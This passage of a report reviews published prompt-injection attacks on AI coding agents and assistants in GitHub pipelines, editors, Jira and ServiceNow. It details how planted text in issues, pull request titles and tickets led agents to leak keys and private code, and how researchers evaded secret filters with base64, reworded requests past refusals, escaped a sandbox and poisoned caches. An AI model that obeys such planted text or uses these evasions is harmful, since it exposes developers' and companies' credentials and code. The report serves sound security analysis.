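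They recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything it fetches. They don't report the version of Claude Code, the number of attempts or any reply from Anthropic. SecurityWeek's article on the attack, *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, also includes no comment from Anthropic.

### How close the attacks came to a release

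The table shows where each demonstration falls among the four steps to a release. Step 2 is the assistant's action, and step 3 is a merge or credentials that allow publishing.

| Demonstration | Planted text | Developer's action | Furthest point | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Codex | AGENTS.md written by a dependency | Asked for a new greeting | Step 2: pull request with a delay | No changes planned |
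| Karliner, Cursor and Copilot | Rule file | Asked for a web page | Step 2: page with an outside script | Cursor: users' responsibility; GitHub: same, then a warning |
| Trail of Bits, Copilot coding agent | Issue | Assigned the issue | Step 2: pull request with a backdoor | None reported |
| adnanthekhan, Copilot coding agent | Issue edited after assignment | Assigned the issue | Step 3 if the stolen secrets can publish | Fixed, May to July 2025 |
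| Orca Security, Copilot in Codespaces | Issue | Opened a codespace from it | Step 3 if the stolen token can publish | Patched by February 2026 |
| Legit Security, GitLab Duo | Source code, issues, merge requests | Asked about a file | Step 2: private code leaked | Blocked outside images |
| Legit Security, Copilot Chat | Pull request description | Asked for an explanation | Step 2: private text leaked | Turned off images, August 2025 |
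| Hall and Engelbrecht, Claude Code | Setup notes and error message | Asked it to run the project | Step 2: commands on the developer's machine | None reported |

The attacks on Copilot's coding agent and on Codespaces that stole credentials came closest to a release, because write access to a repository lets an attacker change the code without persuading a reviewer. If a project publishes automatically whenever its main branch changes, and nothing else protects that branch, there is little to stop the attacker's change from being released, but if a maintainer builds each release by hand, the attacker still has to get the change past that person. The attack on Claude Code could also reach step 3 if the developer stores credentials for publishing on the attacked machine.

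None of these changes was released to outside users. Trail of Bits took altered code the furthest by running the backdoored application, but the program was its own and ran on its own machine.

### What a demonstration proves

A demonstration proves that an attack path existed on one version of a product, on a day its author chose. This is enough to refute a claim that the product can't be attacked that way. A fix or a bounty from the maker is good further confirmation, and the attacks on GitLab Duo, Copilot Chat and Codespaces all have at least one of these. Trail of Bits left its issue and pull request online, so others can at least inspect what happened. The published accounts of the 0DIN test include no such support.

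Demonstrations don't establish a success rate, because researchers can reword a planted text until it works and seldom report how often it failed. Trail of Bits drew up four rules for writing text that an agent will reliably follow, so its result reflects the work of a practised attacker. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* is more exact than most. It reports that an instruction in a file's name could steer version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat, running Claude Sonnet 4, but not on every attempt.

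Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, also tested attacks on Copilot Chat. The Stack reports that he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model but could still trick it reliably. The two findings are compatible, since the attacks differed, but "reliably" and "not on every attempt" are not measured success rates. Measuring a rate takes controlled experiments, such as those researchers have run with poisoned rule files.

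The developer's part is usually staged too. A real maintainer might ignore the stranger's issue, fix it by hand or read the lock file. But a real attacker could try many projects and would need only one careless maintainer. A demonstration can't show which of these matters more.

Many of those who found these weaknesses also sell a remedy. Orca ends its account with an invitation to see its security platform, 0DIN offers a datasheet for its scanner, and Pillar directs readers to a scanner for rule files. This gives the firms a reason to describe their findings in the strongest terms, though it doesn't make the findings false. Karliner calls the rule-file attack "virtually invisible", although the added script is legible in the finished page. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single run but write that one link "hits everyone who opens it with Claude Code".

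Stepankin, who had no outside product to sell, found similar results. *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published by GitHub, describes several flaws he found in GitHub's own extension. These flaws could let a malicious issue or pull request leak a developer's GitHub token or run code without the developer's confirmation. He and the VS Code team addressed them before he described them.

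*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies but does not independently repeat any of their experiments, so its success rates depend on the original tests. Later accounts can also describe a demonstration as an incident. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the Copilot Chat attack as an incident with "realized harm". But the private repository shown in Legit's account belonged to Legit, and the firm reports no theft from anyone else.

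## Demonstrations on agents that run unattended in build pipelines

A developer who uses an agent in an editor chooses the task and can watch the commands run. In a pipeline, a stranger can start the agent by opening an issue or pull request. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a sequence in which a bot reads a pull request before any person does, runs some commands it finds there and posts the output, and the maintainer reads the exchange the next morning.

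Microsoft notes that engineers built pipelines for fixed jobs such as running tests and deploying builds. An agent adds a step in which ordinary language can work as an instruction. Workflows pass secrets such as keys to programs as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system stores for each running program. On Linux, a program can read its own variables from a special file, and sometimes those of other programs. An agent allowed to run only a harmless-looking command for printing files can therefore sometimes print the project's keys.

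Between December 2025 and July 2026, security researchers published four sets of attacks on agents that run unattended in build pipelines. All of them needed the model to follow the planted text. They also relied on other failures, which differed between the sets and largely determined whether an outsider could have changed released software or only seen secrets and private code.

### Keys posted in an issue

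In December 2025 the security firm Aikido named a pattern it had found in workflows that use Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference, calling it PromptPwnd. These workflows put strangers' text into a prompt and give the model powerful access tokens, along with tools that can publish what it finds. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an attack on the triage workflow from Google's own Gemini CLI repository.

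The workflow passed the title and body of each new issue to Gemini for sorting. Google's engineers had first stored this text in environment variables, a standard protection against script injection. This does not protect against prompt injection, because the language model still reads the same text.

The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token with write access. It could use four commands, including one that edits issues. Aikido's researchers wrote an issue about a broken login button and added a passage that imitated extra text from GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file. Gemini followed the passage and replaced the issue's text with the API key and the GitHub token.

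Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. The researchers had worked on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so they exposed no real keys. On the real repository, an attacker would have had to use the GitHub token before it expired at the end of the job. If the token gave write access to the code, as Daelman's list of permissions suggests, the attacker might have been able to change the program in that time. An API key doesn't expire with the job, but it mainly lets a thief use the model at Google's expense.

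Daelman also writes that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. He doesn't name them, and he adds that "only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths today". Some workflows require the attacker to be a collaborator on the project. The figure is therefore best read as a count of companies with a risky workflow, not of companies that an outsider could have attacked. Aikido sells a scanner that looks for such workflows.

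Daelman's remarks on rival products are more careful and agree with the makers' documentation. Codex becomes vulnerable only if a project changes two settings, one that lets anyone start it and one that restores its administrator rights. With Claude Code Action, changing one setting is enough. He reports that if outsiders can start Claude, it is "almost always possible" to leak a privileged token, but he gives no number of attempts.

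### Pull request titles and Copilot's safeguards

On 15 April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He named the method "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers attackers use to direct hacked machines. In these attacks, both the instructions and the stolen data travel through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces his post. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

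The first target was Claude Code Security Review, a separate Anthropic product that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools and passed on every environment variable. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained commands. Claude listed the running programs together with their variables, and the product published the result, including the Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a comment as a "security finding". The same output appeared in the workflow's log, where a maintainer is less likely to notice it.

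Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws, and paid Guan $100. It replied that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command that lists programs, and added warnings to the documentation. Guan objects that another ordinary command gives the same information. GitHub withholds secrets from forks' pull requests unless a project has changed this, as Guan concedes, so the high score fits projects that have made that change better than others.

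Google's Gemini CLI Action read an issue's title, body and comments. Researchers added a section falsely labelled as trusted content, and Gemini then ignored its safety instructions and posted its API key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

The attack on Copilot's cloud agent is only partly unattended, because a maintainer has to assign the issue. It is also the most informative of the three, because GitHub had built three safeguards around the model and Guan got past all of them:

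- A filter removed secrets from the shell in which Copilot runs commands. The program that had started the shell still held them, as did the MCP server, and Copilot could read their variables from the shell.
- A scanner looked for tokens before Copilot uploaded its work, but it recognised them by their opening letters. Copilot first converted the data to base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain characters, which hid those letters.
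- A firewall limited outgoing connections, but it had to let Copilot upload its changes to GitHub, and the stolen data left in that upload.

The resulting pull request contained a file with four encoded credentials. Guan had hidden his instructions in an HTML comment in the issue. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's documentation, which states that Copilot never receives such comments, and with Trail of Bits' August 2025 test, in which GitHub removed them. Either the filter had a gap or it wasn't active in the version Guan tested.

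GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that "does not present a significant security risk" and saying it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the part of Copilot's code that showed GitHub had designed the filter to prevent exactly this problem. GitHub then reopened the report, described the problem as an architectural limitation, and paid him $500. It was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* mentions a GitHub security plan from March 2026 that includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for workflows in general.

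Guan's evidence against GitHub's first answer is strong, because there would be little reason to build a filter for secrets that didn't matter. But how much harm the theft could do depends on what the four credentials permit, and the demonstration stopped after exposing them.

### A check that let every app through

Claude Code Action normally refuses to run for people without write access. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reported on 1 June that outsiders had been able to bypass this check by using a GitHub app, a program that acts on GitHub under its own name. The action accepted every app, apparently on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed it. But an outsider's app can open issues on a public project that has never installed it.

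When Claude responded to a mention, a further check confirmed that a human had started the run. Workflows with their own prompt did not have this check, and Anthropic used one such workflow to triage issues on the main Claude Code repository.

The workflow told Claude to fetch the new issue with a tool. RyotaK, of the security firm GMO Flatt Security, wrote the issue's description to look like an error message saying that the fetch had failed, with directions for trying again, and Claude ran the commands in it. Claude Code allows simple file-printing commands without approval, so Claude could print its environment variables. The workflow also allowed Claude to edit issues, so it could put the variables where RyotaK could read them.

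The most valuable variables were credentials for requesting an identity token from GitHub. This token proves to an outside service which repository and workflow a request comes from. Anthropic's server exchanges it for a second token, which belongs to the Claude GitHub app and allows changes to the project's code and workflow files. An attacker with the credentials could make the same exchange.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have changed the code that other projects' pipelines download and run. RyotaK shows a test commit he made using the vulnerability, which takes his demonstration to the third of the four steps to release. He did not demonstrate the fourth, which The Hacker News (2026) reports as a possibility. RyotaK writes that every project using the action would have been compromised, but this slightly overstates the risk because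 projects pinned to an exact commit of the action would have kept the old code.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default. The next day he reported a second problem, which an attacker could exploit without an app. Anthropic's triage workflow and the example it published for others to copy both had the setting that lets anyone start Claude. He argues that the setting isn't safe even for workflows that only label issues, the use that Anthropic's documentation recommended. Permission to label issues also allows editing and deleting other people's issues, and the workflow needs an Anthropic API key, which is worth stealing. The action also posted a summary of each run that anyone could read.

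An attacker could combine these weaknesses into a longer attack. The attacker first opens an issue that leads Claude to reveal the triage job's token in the summary. When a trusted user later asks Claude for help in an issue, the attacker uses the token to rewrite that issue before Claude reads it. A second workflow, whose app token can change code, then treats the text as the trusted user's own. adnanthekhan had used similar timing against Copilot. Here the attacker would have had little time, because a job's automatic token expires when the job ends and Anthropic's triage step had a five-minute limit.

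Anthropic fixed the action in several rounds between February and April, and RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 as containing the fixes. The action no longer publishes its summaries by default, and it removes secrets from the environment of the commands Claude runs. Anthropic also replaced GitHub's command-line tool with one it wrote to reject suspicious requests. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the run starts, but CodeAnt AI later found a way around this protection in version 1.0.185.

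Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 and paid $4,800 in all, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. That score is lower than the 9.4 for Claude Code Security Review, which is odd because RyotaK's attack could have reached far more projects. The scores evidently don't measure how many people depend on the affected software.

RyotaK still advises against letting outsiders start Claude, whatever permissions it has. He has reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. A flaw that Microsoft published on 5 June supports his caution, because it was in the tool Claude uses to read files. An attacker who could influence Claude might direct that tool to sensitive files on the runner.

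### Private code in a public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a team describe a workflow in ordinary language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out. Levi's *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, describes an attack on one such workflow. The workflow ran when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

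Levi's team at Noma Security opened an issue that read like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automatic rule assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the introductory files from one public and one private repository. It then posted both files in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this, but Levi tried different wordings until one worked. Adding one ordinary linking word led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing.

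The repositories belonged to Noma, and Levi published links to the issue and the workflow run. In the set-up he describes, the agent could read files and post comments but couldn't change code. An attacker could have obtained private source code and any passwords left in it this way, but couldn't have altered a release without finding such a password.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product and writes that the attacker needs no access or credentials, though opening an issue requires a GitHub account. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording. That seems fairer, because GitHub's automatic token covers only the workflow's own repository and a team has to give the agent wider access deliberately.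 GitHub's guidance also advises against unnecessary permissions. But a team that relied on the guardrail would have had some reason to feel safe.

Noma informed GitHub before publishing. In July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub hadn't yet documented it. An organisation can protect itself by removing the agent's access to private repositories from any workflow that reads issues filed by outsiders.

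### Disclosures from August to November 2026

The firm Novee Security presented three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Elad Meged of Novee had tested the agents on the makers' own repositories. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the faults lay in the harness, the ordinary software around the model. For example, the harness approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default.

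The flaw in Gemini CLI received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Meged used the configuration that Google recommended for untrusted input, but the program didn't enforce one of that configuration's restrictions when it ran a command. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that an attacker could have stolen a GitHub token from the process that started the agent, changed the main Gemini CLI repository, and so reached the organisations that use the program. Google described its fix as an update to the trust model, which appears to be the change in version 0.39.1.

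In the Codex case, OpenAI used two agents in sequence to look for duplicate issues. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that an attacker could lead the first agent to create a file containing instructions, which the second then followed. The file, AGENTS.md, was writable because of an error in the rules for marking files read-only. This let outsiders who couldn't add files to the repository themselves give the second agent standing instructions.

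The findings on Claude Code came from several rounds of reports. Meged says that each patch closed one hole and helped him find where to look next. In one attack, Claude encoded stolen data in its requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mynavi News reports that all the makers had fixed their flaws before Novee published, and Meged says that Anthropic paid for each round. But *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended the behaviour as working as designed. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's defence concerned only some of the findings.

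Help Net Security adds that any organisation running one of these agents "out of the box" has the same exposure. That claim is too broad, because Claude Code Action and the Codex Action both restrict who can start them by default.

The latest disclosure, on 11 November, also concerned OpenAI's Codex repository. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, began with an injected instruction in an issue that a Codex agent was supposed to label. They then escaped Codex's sandbox through debugging channels that other software on the runner had left open in the temporary files folder. These channels let them read secrets in another program's memory. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, identifies that program as GitHub's runner software and the secrets as GitHub tokens.

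The last part of the chain was cache poisoning. Pipelines cache downloaded or prepared files for later runs to reuse. If an attacker can place a file in the cache from a job with few permissions, a more privileged job may use it, such as one that builds a release. Worty and Madder targeted the Codex package, which developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Their summary describes the chain as leading "toward" a backdoored package, which is a weaker claim than having published one.

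### What besides the model had to fail

The table compares the four disclosures and the two later cases that came closest to a release. "Besides the model" refers to the weakness that made it harmful for the model to obey the injected instructions.

| Attack | Entry point | Besides the model | Result | Could it have altered a release? | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, Gemini CLI repository | New issue | Powerful tokens and a tool for editing issues | Test keys posted in an issue | Possibly, before the token expired | Fixed within four days |
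| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | No limits on tools | API key and GitHub token exposed | Only if the token could change code | One command blocked |
| Comment and Control, Gemini CLI Action | Issue and comments | Key within the agent's reach | API key exposed | Not with the API key alone | Report accepted |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | Assigned issue | Incomplete filter for secrets | Four credentials exposed | Depends on the credentials | Further limits under study |
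| RyotaK, Claude Code Action | Issue opened by any app | Faulty check of who may start the agent; write access | Test commit | Yes, including the action itself | Check fixed on 16 January 2026 |
| GitLost, GitHub Agentic Workflows | Assigned issue | Read access to private repositories | Private file posted in public | No, only exposed private code | No code fix by July 2026 |
| Novee, Gemini CLI | New issue | Restriction not enforced | Route to a GitHub token | Yes, through the main repository | Fixed before August 2026 |
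| Worty and Madder, Codex repository | New issue | Leaky sandbox and shared cache | Chain towards the npm package | Yes, if completed | Not established |

Only RyotaK's first finding depended on a faulty check of who may start the agent. The PromptPwnd workflow and Anthropic's open triage workflow had no such check to defeat, because the maintainers had invited issues from strangers. GitLost and the PromptPwnd case both resulted mainly from excess permissions. In the PromptPwnd case, the agent had a cloud access token that it didn't need for sorting issues.

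Meged's view that the model is only the delivery mechanism fits the flaws he found and points to the parts that a maker can repair reliably. It fits GitLost poorly, because there the harness let the agent read files and post a comment, both of which it was permitted to do, and the model's obedience to the injected text connected the two. Controlled tests such as those of Isbarov and colleagues can measure how often models obey such text.

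### Why a patch leaves copies exposed

When Google corrects the triage workflow in the Gemini CLI repository, projects that copied the earlier version keep the old text because GitHub does not update their copies. Anthropic's example also spread through copying. RyotaK writes that many projects inherited the setting that lets anyone start Claude, and Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to the ones it had attacked.

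A flaw in the action's own code is easier to repair. Most examples refer to the action by a general label such as "v1", and a project that uses the label gets the corrected code on its next run. The repaired check for apps could reach those projects this way without any work by their maintainers. But a line in a project's own file that switches the check off stays there until someone deletes it.

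Some projects tie themselves to one exact version of an action, which protects them if an attacker tampers with a later one. But they also keep the old flaws until a maintainer updates the version by hand, and the maintainer may not know there is a reason to. Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему* reports that none of the three makers published an advisory on Comment and Control or gave it a CVE number, the standard public label for a software flaw. Guan said he knew for certain that some users were still running a vulnerable version.

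Even a delay of a few weeks can matter. RyotaK reported Anthropic's open triage workflow on 17 January 2026, and an attacker exploited a similar one at Cline on 17 February.

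## Demonstrations through Jira and ServiceNow tickets

Outsiders can often write in a company's ticket system, even though it looks more private than a public GitHub project. Customers file tickets through a web portal, and some companies automatically turn emails to their support address into tickets. An employee's AI assistant may read these tickets with the employee's access, which can extend to other customers' tickets, internal documents and the company's code.

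An injected instruction is also easy to hide in a ticket. People expect a bug report to contain error messages, long strings of characters and steps for reproducing a fault, so a strange passage attracts little attention.

Between June 2025 and August 2026, five security firms published attacks on assistants connected to Jira or to ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle requests to their IT departments. Most of these attacks stole data or altered records. None changed production code, the version of a program that people use, though two exposed the kind of credentials that might let an attacker change it.

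### Internal data returned in a support ticket

Jira Service Management is the version of Jira that companies use as a help desk. Atlassian's MCP server connects assistants to it and to Confluence, Atlassian's system for shared documents. Atlassian launched the server in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. A month later, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, described an attack on this combination. The three work for the network security firm Cato Networks. Their attack has four steps:

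1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains an injected instruction.
2. A support engineer asks an assistant for help with the ticket. In the test, the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet and used Atlassian's MCP server.
3. The assistant follows the instruction with the engineer's permissions and collects internal data that the outsider isn't allowed to see.
4. The assistant writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

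The outsider never connects to the MCP server, so a company can't prevent the attack by restricting who may use the server. A firewall wouldn't help much either, because the data leaves in an ordinary reply to a customer.

The attacker can reach only what the support engineer can reach, although Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attacker gains "full access". Cato's researchers also used a Google search to show that many companies have public service portals. These companies are possible targets, but the search doesn't show whether the staff behind their portals use an assistant.

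Waizel and colleagues published a diagram and a video of the test. They don't report the number of attempts or any response from Atlassian, and they write that the risk "is not about a specific vendor". They recommend a rule that blocks the assistant's requests to create, add or edit anything through MCP, or at least raises an alert. Cato sells a product that can enforce such a rule. Blocking these requests would have stopped the fourth step, but the assistant would still read the outsider's instruction, and it could no longer post replies or update tickets.

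The test affected only tickets, but the researchers also imagine an attack that goes further. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files an improvement request. A product manager answers it with an automatic reply, and the assistant comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. A test engineer follows the link, and malware reaches the engineer's machine. From there the attacker might get to the code. Nobody tested this, and the researchers don't explain how opening a page would install the malware. The same comment on every open issue might also make someone suspicious.

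### Secrets from a developer's machine

A developer's editor usually has more of the access an attacker needs to change software than a help desk does. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test with the code editor Cursor, connected to Jira through an MCP server. Marina Simakov of Zenity published it on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk's *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). The attacker needs no Jira account. Many companies synchronise Jira with a support system such as Zendesk, so an email to the support address can become a Jira ticket, which a developer may then ask Cursor to deal with.

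Simakov's first ticket asked for API keys, and Cursor refused on security grounds. She then replaced "API keys" with an everyday word and described the format of the string she wanted. Cursor searched the project, found an access token and leaked it.

Her second target was a file outside the project, where she had stored dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Cursor refused several versions of the request. It complied when she encoded the instruction, presented it as material for troubleshooting and again avoided any word for credentials. Cursor's protection setting for files outside the project was on, but it didn't stop Cursor from reading the file.

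Cursor then prepared a web request that contained the credentials. Simakov writes that the request was never sent because she had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval, but she also describes the set-up as having auto-run on. With two-way synchronisation, Cursor could also have put the credentials in a comment on the ticket, and Zendesk could have passed the comment back to the attacker.

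The refusals show that the model's training had some effect, but they would be only a modest obstacle to an attacker who practiced the attack on their own copy of Cursor before sending the email. Zenity calls the attack "0click", but the developer has to ask Cursor about the ticket, and must also approve the actions that carry out the theft unless they have turned on auto-run. Zenity considers auto-run common because approving every action is tiring.

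The Cursor team replied on 30 June 2025, three days after Zenity's report, that this was "a known issue". It advised users to review each MCP server and connect only to those that access trusted content. This advice is difficult to follow with Jira, because the same server delivers tickets from colleagues and strangers. For secrets stored in a repository, the team also recommended `.cursorignore`, a file that lists what Cursor should ignore. That might have protected the token in the project, but the recommendation did not cover the cloud credentials, which were stored elsewhere. Zenity Labs treats the file as a best-effort protection, not a guarantee.

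Reviewing MCP servers also misses the tools built into a coding assistant. Snyk reports that its scanner would not have detected this attack because it checked only the servers that users had installed, and Cursor's tools for reading files and requesting web pages come with Cursor itself. Snyk has since extended the scanner to cover them.

This was the ticket attack that came closest to production. Real cloud credentials with the right permissions can let a thief change a company's production servers without a pull request or a merge. Simakov used dummy credentials, so her test shows only that Cursor would find them and prepare to send them.

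### A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow's Now Assist AI agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published an attack that uses this feature. Aaron Costello, who found the attack, calls it second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a record, and the text takes effect when someone else's agent reads that record.

Three defaults make the handover possible. The language model that Now Assist uses by default supports "agent discovery", the search for another agent that can help. Agents published to the same channel, such as the standard chat window, automatically join the same team. ServiceNow marks each agent as discoverable when a company publishes it. When an agent can't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for another that can.

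Costello set up a channel that only an administrator could use and added two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One can read, summarise and categorise incident tickets. The other can read, create and change records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general table of tasks. He also created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As this user, Costello filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the text of another, confidential ticket into this one before doing its job. Costello added that the agent could look for other agents to help. When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, the record-managing agent made the copy. The user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

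The attack works because Now Assist agents, by default, have the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. The access rules therefore worked as intended. They would have refused the low-privileged user, but they gave the agents access because the agents were acting for the administrator.

In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to give a malicious user the administrator role. The possible damage depends on what the agents in the team can do.

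ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It clarified its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed its customers about the risk. The feature was still on by default when AdExchanger interviewed Costello in early 2026. He wants it to be off unless a company turns it on. He told the magazine that the only real fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions, but conceded that this would take away some of the benefit of automation.

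ServiceNow's answer describes the design accurately, since agents are supposed to find one another and work for whoever asks. But the design also includes protection against prompt injection, which didn't stop the attack.

AppOmni states that Costello's attack succeeds only when the agents' tools run without supervision. The Hacker News writes that attackers can exploit Now Assist's "default configurations", which is correct for agent discovery and teams, but AppOmni doesn't say whether the two agents in the test run unsupervised by default. A company can require supervision for any tool that changes records or sends email. It can also put harmless agents and powerful ones in separate teams, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

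Unlike the outsiders in Cato's and Zenity's tests, the attacker here has a very limited account on the company's ServiceNow system. The copied ticket has no connection to program code. A stolen administrator role would be more serious, because companies also use ServiceNow to set up servers and synchronise user accounts. Varonis, another security firm, describes these uses in research summarised in HeadTopics' *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*. Costello didn't try to use that role to reach a company's software.

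Three later ServiceNow flaws are easy to confuse with this attack because reports on them mention its "AI Platform" or Now Assist. None of them requires a model to follow planted text:

- The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) describes another of Costello's discoveries, in which someone without an account could act as any user. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025.
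- The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) concerns a bug that let strangers run code on a customer's system. ServiceNow released patches in June 2026. The security firm Defused Cyber reported attacks in July, but ServiceNow said it had seen none on the systems it hosts.
- On 30 November 2026, Varonis reported that people with certain limited roles could put a script in a ticket template or behind a Now Assist button and take over the session of an administrator who used it. ServiceNow has corrected the way it evaluates these scripts, according to HeadTopics. This resembles script injection, because ordinary software runs the attacker's text.

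### A planted document and a crafted link

Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, searches Jira, Confluence and any other services a company connects, such as Slack or Microsoft 365. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is on by default for apps on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In August 2026, two security firms published attacks in which Rovo collected a user's data and sent it to an outside server. The attacks differ in how the attacker's text reached Rovo, and Atlassian has confirmed a fix for only one of them.

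PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August, describes an attack that begins when a user uploads a guide to organising a backlog and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. The guide contains a hidden instruction. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, then adds what it finds to the address of a page on the attacker's website and opens that address. The attacker reads the data in the website's log. A user who returns to the chat later sees only suggestions for the tickets.

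An organisation can turn off Rovo's web search, but this didn't stop the attack because the setting left a separate tool for opening web pages. PromptArmor traces the problem to that tool, which doesn't check whether Rovo built the web address itself.

PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of the hidden instruction, but the attack it published uses an uploaded file. A ticket would probably suit an attacker better, since nobody would need to upload anything. PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News disputes the label because the user has to give Rovo the file and make a request. If the instruction were in a ticket, an ordinary question about open tickets might be enough to trigger the attack.

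PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number two days later, but PromptArmor heard nothing more despite sending two reminders. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. An article on Atlassian's community site, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, says it cannot, because Rovo filters a file's content before the model receives it. PromptArmor's result contradicts this, unless the filter has changed since.

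The other attack, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), needs no document. Atlassian let people create links that opened Rovo's chat with a question already filled in. Varonis found that when a signed-in user clicked such a link, Rovo immediately acted on the text in it, without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The attacker didn't need to know which organisation the user belonged to, because Atlassian filled that in. Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites by itself, could be used to send data out.

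The researchers obtained a private API key from a Confluence page. They also tested the technique on Jira and on data from SharePoint and Outlook, according to The Hacker News. This is the best documented of the five findings because Atlassian paid $6,000 for the report and fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the researcher who reported it confirmed that the fix worked.

The link's text reaches Rovo as though the user had typed it, with the full authority of a user's request. It therefore falls outside the usual meaning of an injected instruction, which is text an assistant processes while reading something else. Filtering tickets and documents wouldn't catch it, and removing the link feature wouldn't stop instructions planted in a document. An attacker could put the link in a ticket, but an employee would still have to click it.

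To show what Rovo can reach, Varonis asked it to list its data sources. The list included Bitbucket, Atlassian's service for storing code. A model's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, although the tests confirm several of the other entries. Even if Rovo can read code in Bitbucket, neither firm had it change any. The API key could be more useful to an attacker, depending on what it gives access to.

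Varonis writes that companies can't fully uninstall Rovo. The Hacker News reports that administrators can block it for individual apps, but on a site with several Jira apps the chat remains available as long as one of them has Rovo enabled. Companies can also limit the damage by restricting what each employee, and therefore Rovo, can see. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports that anyone has used these attacks against a real organisation.

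### How a ticket could become code

An attacker without stolen credentials can change production code through a planted ticket only if an agent turns tickets into code and someone merges the result. Such agents are now ordinary products. In March 2026, GitHub released a public preview of an integration between Jira and Copilot's coding agent (GitHub, 2026). An employee assigns a Jira ticket to Copilot, which reads the description and comments, makes the change on its own and opens a draft pull request on GitHub. The integration became generally available in June. Atlassian's app store lists 1,777 installations, but not how many of the companies let outsiders file tickets.

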